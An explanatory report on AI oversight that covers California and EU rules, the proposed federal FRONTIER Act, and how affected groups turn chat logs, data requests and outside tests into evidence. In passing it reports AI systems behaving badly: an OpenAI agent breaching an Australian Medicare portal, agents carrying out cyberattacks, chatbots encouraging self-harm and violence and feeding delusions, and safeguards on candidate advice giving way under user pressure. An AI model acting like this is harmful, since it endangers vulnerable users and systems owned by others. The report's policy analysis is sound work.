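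A company that volunteers for such an audit may get some help in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The firm says the exact meaning is unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If a family sued the maker of the invented chatbot, the company could present its audit and the family could respond with its saved conversations. This seems fairer than giving audited companies immunity. But a company that expects a bad report can choose not to ask for one, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was hiding something or saving money.

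On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The law firm gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May 2027 in its main text and 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines, so an auditor should check the order before relying on either.

The order also set up the panel of four experts that reported in November. As well as state-assigned evaluations, the panel recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards and could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce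 bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, CalMatters reported.

Connecticut has an IVO pilot too.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the step from draft to bill took only seven weeks. Its duties rise with the size of the company:

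- Every developer that has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish a report on each new one by the day of release and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer has taken in more than $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development over the previous three years. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
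- A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only its own staff use.

The bill therefore separates checking compliance from judging the rules, which answers Fathom's complaint about mere compliance checks.

The legal definition of "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200bn and had a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100bn, so by simple arithmetic the model passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the disaster would harm everyone. Future regulations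 might set a stricter method, but as the text stands, a private IVO would do much of the weighing. Hadfield and Clark would leave that weighing to elected governments.

The access rights are much stronger than anything METR or Apollo Research has negotiated. An IVO could demand access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any important limit the developer placed on it. It would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the text first. The developer could still redact the public version to protect trade secrets, security and privacy. If a state or federal attorney general thought the developer had cut too much, the official running the scheme would have 30 days to review the redactions.

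That official is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would lose its licence if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified fell short. In the last case, it could keep its licence by proving that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is close to the "vigilant" incentive from the game models, because the IVO would be penalised for missing problems but not for finding them.

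The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a finding, much like the backchecks in Gujarat, but could go years without doing so.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Only victims of death or serious injury could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's fines fall on developers, so a dishonest IVO would mainly risk its licence. If half of the verifier's possible $40m loss in the earlier collusion example came from lawsuits, immunity would cut its expected loss from $4m to $2m, and a smaller favour would be enough to keep it quiet. Credit rating agencies had a similar shield before 2008. The argument for immunity is that no small nonprofit could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, so few might apply without protection.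 A cap on damages would address that concern while preserving more of the incentive to be honest.

The American fine of $1m a day would hurt a developer that only just qualified as very large, since its revenue would be about $4.6m a day. A company with $50bn in yearly revenue takes in $137m a day and would lose less than 1% of that. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5bn, an amount the American fine would take more than four years to reach.

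### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict or recall the model. Its power to fine these developers began in August 2026.

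The Act doesn't explicitly require outside testing. That duty appears in the July 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Because there are so few verifiers, developers could often truthfully claim the second exception.

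An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Those duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The delay doesn't affect general-purpose models, but it does affect systems used to decide who gets a job or a loan, so people with the most ordinary complaints will wait longest for protection.

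### The line at 10²⁶ operations

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model by the number of calculations used to train it. A developer knows this number before release and an official can check it, whereas experts may argue for months about how dangerous a model is. LawAI, a legal research group, defends thresholds because laws need to draw lines somewhere, even where risk is continuous. It also warns that thresholds based on computing may become obsolete as training gets more efficient.

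That may have happened already. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

Kaplan's count is comparable to the bill's only if it includes the later stages of training. The bill counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the bill's threshold, but the original run alone would fall under it. If Kaplan's figure leaves out the later stages, the bill would cover more Claude models than the figure suggests. If it includes them, the bill would miss most of a leading developer's models from 2026.

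Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and it would need a safety framework and an IVO's review if it met the size tests. But the framework need only cover its frontier models, and only frontier models can trigger incident reports or emergency orders. The law could therefore apply to a company without covering its most capable product.

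Officials couldn't correct this under the July text because, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill also directs the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best captures dangerous models, taking account of advances in efficiency, which nearly always justify a lower threshold. If training became three times as efficient each year, matching a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after, well below the threshold.

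There is a reasonable case for a threshold that can only go up. It would stop a future official from extending the rules to universities and start-ups, and models that seem dangerous now may seem ordinary once defences improve. But the size tiers already address the concern about small companies, because the costly duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1bn. For other developers, a lower threshold would mostly add release and incident reports.

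The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The Commission can change it and can also designate individual models below it based on factors such as their abilities or number of users. Designation gives officials more discretion, so developers need a way to contest it. The EU's approach still looks like the better design, because a threshold fixed in 2026 is unlikely to identify the dangerous models of 2028.

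### How soon must a company report an incident?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay like this can do harm even when the first breach did little. Suppose the agent had got in through a fault in software that 26 other agencies used, and attackers were breaking into two of them a week. A warning after 72 hours would come when they had broken into at most one. After 15 days they would have broken into about four, and after three months all 26.

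California's existing law, SB 53, probably wouldn't have covered the breach, because it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss causes death or bodily injury. Newsom's September order asked the experts whether reporting should expand to loss-of-control events in general, and the panel recommended broader reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days.

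The FRONTIER Act would treat any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, whatever the damage. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a company hadn't lost control of an agent it could still switch off. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it would start later for a developer that doesn't monitor its agents closely. The report would go to Washington, and unless somebody's life was at immediate risk, nothing in the bill would oblige the developer or the Under Secretary to tell Australia.

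No one would have to warn the other 26 agencies either. The Under Secretary must limit access to incident reports to staff who need them, and would give Congress anonymous totals of incidents once a year from 2028. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, which helps a little. Some secrecy is necessary until a weakness is fixed, but the shorter deadline would have been much more useful with a duty to warn those exposed.

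Short deadlines also produce worse reports, because a company may need more than three days to understand what happened. The bill sensibly lets a developer amend its report later. The greater risk may be that some reports go unread, because the Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report but could choose whether to review those from members of the public.

This system would do little for the families in the chatbot example, even if the Under Secretary read everything. A harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. A chatbot that mishandled crises one user at a time could contribute to many deaths without triggering a report. The European code sets a ten-day deadline for reporting a single death involving a model with systemic risk, so it could cover such a case if the chatbot ran on such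 a model.

Staff can also report problems, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. Employees could report an incident through the public channel, but a company may ignore its own safety framework before any incident occurs. California already protects AI whistleblowers, and the panel would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, employees may not report violations without such protection.

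### When can a government halt a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its use inside the company, if the Secretary found that it posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The Secretary would have to prove the case with adequate evidence but would also decide it, perhaps after a hearing before an officer the Secretary chose. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order that gave the facts and reasons in writing. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July.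 The Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making a fresh finding, and the bill sets no limit on renewals.

Before the final order, courts could review the decision only on constitutional grounds. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in one federal court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The penalty for violating it would be up to $10m a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

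Forty-five days without a court is a long time for a developer, because a rival may release a better model in the meantime. But a judge who paused the order on the first day could let the catastrophe happen. The compromise seems defensible if the Secretary uses it only for imminent dangers. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent for that.

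A competing bill from Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler would require a review before release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models, and the agency would have 30 days to review each one, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That rule would protect companies from delays if the agency fails to act, but it would also allow an administration to let any model through by doing nothing.

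### Governments with something to gain

The US Atomic Energy Commission developed and promoted nuclear power while also licensing reactors and setting their safety rules. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the new regulator still deals with a small number of companies in one industry, as the more cooperative Australian agencies did.

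The FRONTIER Act would put AI safety inside the Department of Commerce, whose main work is helping American business grow. The Under Secretary would answer to the Secretary, who could issue or refuse an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions, after reports that Commerce had moved too slowly against a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips. The department says it followed proper procedure, and the inquiry doesn't establish that the holdings influenced him. But the Act could create a similar conflict of interest, because the Secretary would decide whether to halt models that run on Nvidia's chips.

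The office might be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line among the definitions establishes the under secretary's post. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one wouldn't need Senate approval. The earlier draft gave similar work to CAISI, with $100m a year and freedom to pay technical experts more. The July bill has no budget for the new office, which would have to write most of the rules within 180 days.

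The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a model that became dangerous in the army's hands could fall outside the IVO's review. Gottheimer's choice of the NSA as tester raises a similar question, since the agency breaks into foreign computer systems and may want to use a model's hacking skills as well as guard against them.

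Without settled rules, US oversight of AI models changed abruptly in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

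The government may have had good reasons for stopping the models, and details of a test for weapons skills could help someone cheat on it. But a state can keep the test questions secret and still publish who must submit a model, how long the review takes, what standard the model must meet and how to appeal. If it doesn't publish these rules, developers can't tell whether a model was stopped for safety or as a punishment, and the public can't tell whether a model was approved after a thorough review or as a favour.

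The FRONTIER Act would help by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. But because the clause depends on the stated reason, an administration that cited export policy or gave no reason could argue that the clause didn't apply.

Closeness to industry can distort testing as much as hostility toward it can. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that CAISI tests models through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway also doubts that a working group designed with the companies under review can be independent.

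### Courts, legislatures and the states

Courts mostly guard against a government that does too much. A developer can challenge a final emergency order, and the judge can read the written reasons. Someone harmed by a model the Secretary chose not to halt has no comparable recourse. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to reply.

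Legislatures can ask questions on behalf of people who can't sue. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to send each emergency order to congressional committees within three days and report on the use of the power twice a year. Congress's own auditors would report yearly on whether the IVOs were independent of the AI industry. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Committees have more reason to read these orders and reports when a rival party runs them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, while a Republican holds the White House, so from January committees should have strong "personal motives", in Madison's phrase, to check the executive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that the same division makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

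State attorneys general can also bring cases that Washington ignores. Those who signed up under the FRONTIER Act could receive incident and assessment reports and sue developers for the bill's ordinary fines. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, without waiting for any new law. Under the bill, however, once the federal Attorney General sued over a violation, no state could start its own case on it, and any state case already under way would pause. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it first and settle cheaply, although the states could resume if the federal case ended without a binding result.

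Much depends on whether states can keep their own laws. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. California's proposed compulsory audits would probably be blocked too. States could still regulate harm to minors, including content that promotes self-harm, so they could more easily protect a teenager than an adult using the invented chatbot.

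Industry's case for one national rulebook rests on cost. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimated that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes. The estimate is of little use for judging the narrower FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers of the largest models.

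On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. The full text hasn't appeared, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. Under the revised bill, the federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while the panel's 48-hour deadline would stand. A state law that set a 48-hour deadline but covered fewer companies would be harder to classify, and someone would have to decide whether it was more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who that would be. A court seems a safer choice than the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the answer.

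The federal executive has moved against state AI laws without waiting for a statute. A December 2025 order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users, if minors could foreseeably reach them, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia has since unseated a sitting state senator.

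State officials also have interests that could bias their oversight. California is home to several of the largest AI companies, and commentators widely expect Governor Gavin Newsom to run for president, which gives him reasons both to please the industry and to oppose it publicly. But fifty state attorneys general are unlikely to share the same bias, and a developer would find it harder to win over all of them than one Secretary of Commerce.

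These checks do little if the federal government receives a warning and stays silent. The bill could address this by requiring the Secretary to answer every IVO referral in writing within a fixed number of days and to send Congress a copy. Officials would then have to consider how a signed refusal would look if a disaster followed.

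## How can affected groups turn their experience into evidence?

The people who first notice a harm rarely have a laboratory, a lawyer or access to the model, but they do have records such as saved conversations, payslips and refusal letters. An outsider who receives these will want to know how the group chose its cases, what it left out, and how many people use the system without trouble.

### What tests before release miss

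Pre-release tests last days or weeks, but some people talk to a chatbot for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Messages in which the chatbot declared romantic interest or described itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on.

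Testers also struggle to study vulnerable users. They can write messages in the voice of someone in crisis, but they can't ethically recruit people in crisis and wait to see whether the chatbot makes them worse.

Many faults appear mainly in particular languages. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots the same questions about voting in ten US states, in English and in Spanish. The chatbots answered 71% of the English questions accurately and completely, but only 55% of the Spanish ones. For Meta's chatbot, the figures were 61% and 38%. Speakers of less common languages may well get worse answers. Dias notes that fewer than 20% of the world's people speak English, and that India and Brazil have the most ChatGPT users after the United States.

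The last gap concerns decisions that software and staff make together. Suppose two benefits offices use a program that wrongly flags 40 of every 1,000 honest claims as fraud. In one office, caseworkers check each flag and catch three quarters of the errors, so 10 honest people lose their payments. In the other, busy caseworkers catch only one error in ten, so 36 do. A test of the program would give the same result in both offices, but a claimants' group that collected refusal letters could find the difference.

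### Case files and donated conversations

A case file records what happened to one person, with supporting documents. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects chat logs from people who have had a break with reality linked to a chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. The radio station WAER (2026) reported that the project's support group had about 200 members in January 2026, some of them friends and relatives. By March the project had gathered stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests, according to a Guardian article that Irish Tech News quotes.

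Such a tally is good evidence that something is going wrong in many places, but it doesn't show that a chatbot caused each case, since some people may already have been falling ill when they started using one. The conversations help because a reader can see who introduced a delusion and how the chatbot answered. In a related paper quoted by Tech Policy Press, Moore and others conclude that users may do a lot to start a delusion, while the chatbot keeps it going.

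Moore and colleagues got some of their logs through the Human Line Project and the rest from volunteers. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to mark by hand, so the researchers listed 28 kinds of message and had a language model look for each. They checked a sample of 560 of the model's judgements, and two of them read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, so the model's raw count for violence was about 60% too high.

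When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. These figures describe the worst cases, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and dropped logs that showed no delusions. At most 19 people wrote the messages, so one or two heavy users could account for much of the result.

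The study is more useful for showing how things go wrong. Many participants had repeated crises while talking to the chatbot, so Moore and colleagues doubt that giving out hotline numbers is enough. They suggest that crisis workers could read flagged conversations and step in directly, an idea that a pass rate on a scripted test would not have prompted.

OpenAI had already described changes in August 2025, including referrals to crisis services and human review when a user seemed at risk of physical harm. Moore and colleagues still found flattery and delusions in the participants' conversations with GPT-5, OpenAI's newer model, though they had too little data to compare it with the older GPT-4o. They couldn't identify which model nine of the 19 participants had used. A group that wants others to be able to repeat its cases should therefore record the date, the product, the version if the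 app displays it, and the whole conversation instead of the worst excerpts. Outside confirmation also helps. For some of these participants, journalists' earlier reporting matched the logs.

Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that cases of this kind were rare, according to a Sky News report that Irish Tech News also quotes. Rare harm can still affect many people. If a product harmed one in 10,000 of its 50 million users, it would harm 5,000 people. The developer can see millions of conversations but usually doesn't learn of a hospital admission that follows one of them, while the family knows about the admission but has only one person's conversations.

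### Surveys

A survey of a random sample can show how common something is, unless it is very rare. Moore and colleagues cite a national survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. This shows that many people are exposed, but not that anyone was harmed.

Rare harms are much harder to survey. Suppose one chatbot user in 1,000 has had a serious break with reality linked to the chatbot. A random survey of 2,000 users would find about two such people, with a 14% chance of finding none. If 1% of the other respondents misread the question and answered yes, they would add about 20 false cases, and the estimated rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

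Surveying a support group's members can't show how common a harm is, since people joined because something had gone wrong, but it can show how the trouble started. Tech Policy Press describes interviews with nine people who had been through such delusions, more than half of whom had first used a chatbot for practical work. The sample is tiny, but the finding is a reason not to limit safeguards to companion products.

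### Records requests and the Uber drivers

People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. One person's file rarely reveals much about a system, but hundreds of files can. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to study how Uber's algorithms pay British drivers. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers.

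Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it moved to "dynamic" pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

The study pooled the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver authorised Worker Info Exchange to request the data, which typically arrived as 40 to 45 separate files. The records didn't link each payment to its trip, so the researchers matched them by time. They held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure, and the drivers cared a great deal about what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court agreed. From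 2020 to 2024, drivers made an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and repairs.

In the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' average hourly pay, as the tribunal defines it, fell from £22.20 to £19.06, adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records for the years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but its median share rose to 29%, and it kept a larger share of the fare on more expensive trips. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, but this is true only of the median.

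In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), an Uber spokesperson said the company didn't recognise the study's figures, that UK drivers had earned over £1bn between January and March, up from a year earlier, and that every driver gets a weekly summary of how fares are split. Higher total earnings don't contradict the study. If the number of drivers rose by 20% and each worked the same hours for 10% less per hour, their total earnings would still rise by 8%.

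Binns and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The 258 volunteers came from about 100,000 UK drivers and may have had more problems than most. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing at the time, so the study can't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall. But Uber has the records of all its drivers and could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing hourly pay under both definitions.

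Worker Info Exchange also estimated that UK drivers had lost $1.6bn in a year, according to TaxiPoint. The group based that figure on a rise in Uber's worldwide commission from 20% to 30%, which is much larger than the rise in the drivers' own records. When a group with good data adds a bigger number from another source, its opponent can easily attack that number.

A group of chatbot users could probably use the same right to recover conversations that members hadn't saved. If a public agency runs the system, a group can also request the agency's documents under freedom of information law, although Anthropic's proposed exemption would exclude incident reports.

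### Tests from outside

Anyone can test a public product without the developer's help. In a matched test, a group submits pairs of applications, or opens pairs of accounts, that differ in only one respect. Suppose it sends a screening program 200 pairs of job applications that are identical except for the names, which are typical of different ethnic groups, and the program accepts 70 from one set and 46 from the other. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and since only the names differ, they are the likely cause. The test can't show how many real applicants lost out, because the group made up the applicants it tested.

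NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a small test of five chatbots. Reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and gave each chatbot identical prompts. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. When the reporters claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's politics. A test this small can show that a safeguard fails in some cases, but not how often.

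NPR also reported on a larger study, done for the democracy research nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that tested seven chatbots and search tools on voters' questions. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have registered too late.

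Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because companies do add protections to the product that voters use. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now includes voting information that Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A test through an API could miss a feature like that. The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of answer, but it was an internal study. Publishing the two sets of replies side by side would let Anthropic and others check it.

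The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June study also put Claude well behind ChatGPT: 64% of Claude's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 89% of ChatGPT's. But it too reached both models through APIs, so it can't rule out the same problem. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they asked each question only once, so the differences between models are only indicative.

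Voting procedures are a good subject for outside testing because questions about them have right answers. De la Fuente and colleagues compiled those answers from official sources before they marked the chatbots' replies. The families in the invented chatbot case have no official list of safe replies to someone in crisis, so they would need to publish their definition of "unsafe" along with the conversations.

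### Lawsuits and incident databases

A lawsuit can uncover documents that no data request covers, such as internal emails about a known fault. According to Moore and colleagues, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including addiction, delusions and suicide. These allegations are unproven until a court tests them, but each side can then challenge the other's evidence, a test that campaign reports rarely face. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) mentions a recent judgment that Meta broke New Mexico's consumer protection law through inadequate safety practices for children. However, a case can take years, and a confidential settlement may keep the documents secret.

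Incident databases gather reports from many sources so that people can look for patterns. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. A December 2025 entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (OECD, 2025), draws on a Chinese-language newspaper article about chatbots that reinforced delusions. It is classed as an incident rather than a hazard because the article described actual harm, including hospitalisations. An entry like this shows that someone reported a harm, but its accuracy depends on the article. One death covered by five newspapers may look like five deaths, and a harm that no newspaper covers won't appear. Developers' legally required incident reports could fill some of these gaps, but they mostly go to governments in confidence.

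### Counting complaints without a total

Case files, complaints and incident databases depend on people coming forward, so they don't show how many others had the same experience and kept quiet, or were happy with the product. Suppose an incident database holds 30 complaints that a chatbot mishandled a crisis. That is three complaints per 1,000 users if the chatbot has 10,000 users, but one per 100,000 if it has three million.

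Drug regulators have the same problem. As Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, explain, they know how many people reported a side effect but not how many took the drug. Their solution is to compare reports with other reports. If a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one drug, compared with its share for all other drugs, someone should look into it. The proportional reporting ratio measures this:

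PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

For the invented chatbot, the four numbers might be:

| | Complaints about a crisis | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented chatbot | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | c = 40 | d = 960 | 1,000 |

Crises make up 30 of the 200 complaints about this chatbot (15%) and 40 of the 1,000 complaints about the others (4%), so their share is 3.75 times as high for this chatbot.

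*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study of drugs that damage the skin, counts a result as a signal only if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, is at least 4. The chatbot easily meets all four conditions, with an interval from about 2.4 to 5.9 and a chi-squared of about 37.

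This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm. It doesn't mean that the chatbot's users are 3.75 times as likely to suffer a crisis, or that the chatbot caused any of the crises. The chatbot may attract more people who are already in distress.

The ratio can also mislead in either direction. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists publicity and duplicate reports among the things that can increase reporting without any new danger. If a news story prompted 30 more families to report old crises, the ratio would rise to 6.5 even though the chatbot's behaviour hadn't changed. If the original 30 complaints turned out to describe only 12 crises, because parents, schools and friends had reported the same ones, the ratio would fall to about 1.65 and the signal would disappear.

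A company could hide a signal just as easily by adding a complaints button. If the button brought in 800 extra complaints about billing, crises would make up 30 of 1,000 complaints, or 3%, and the ratio would drop to 0.75, though no user would be safer. The method also can't detect a fault that every product shares, since it assumes that most other products don't cause the harm. That assumption is riskier for chatbots than for drugs because many chatbots run on the same few models.

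In its guideline, the European Medicines Agency prefers to control false alarms by requiring more reports rather than by raising the threshold for the ratio, which might miss real but modest risks. In large databases, it also favours calculating ratios separately by age group and country. Splitting the chatbot's complaints by age could show whether teenagers account for most of the crises, but with only 30 cases the groups would soon become too small.

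Most importantly, somebody has to follow up on the reports. In drug safety, a signal of a possible side effect should lead experts to read the individual reports and, if necessary, look for other data. Loke and colleagues traced 56 suspected side effects that researchers had published between 2017 and 2021 and found no later study that confirmed any of them. For one of the 56, a later study of patients had found no link. Regulators may do better with the signals they find themselves, but an AI database with nobody responsible for follow-up would probably also leave many warnings uninvestigated.

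Follow-up on the chatbot complaints would start with removing duplicates and reading the 30 conversations. The developer would then have to say how many crisis conversations the chatbot had handled. If it had handled 20,000, and a verifier's tests found 5% of replies unsafe, there would have been about 1,000 unsafe replies, and the 30 complaints would represent about 3% of them.

### Privacy, consent and cost

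This kind of evidence can expose the people who provide it. With members' consent, the Human Line Project removed identifying details from its logs before the researchers saw them. As a result, the researchers got no ages or other background for these members, and only four of the 19 people in the study provided any. The study therefore offers little evidence about who is most at risk.

Worker Info Exchange processed the drivers' raw files on a dedicated laptop that only one senior staff member could use. Researchers received the pooled records with names removed and each driver's number scrambled, so that the driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace a record back to its owner but the researchers couldn't.

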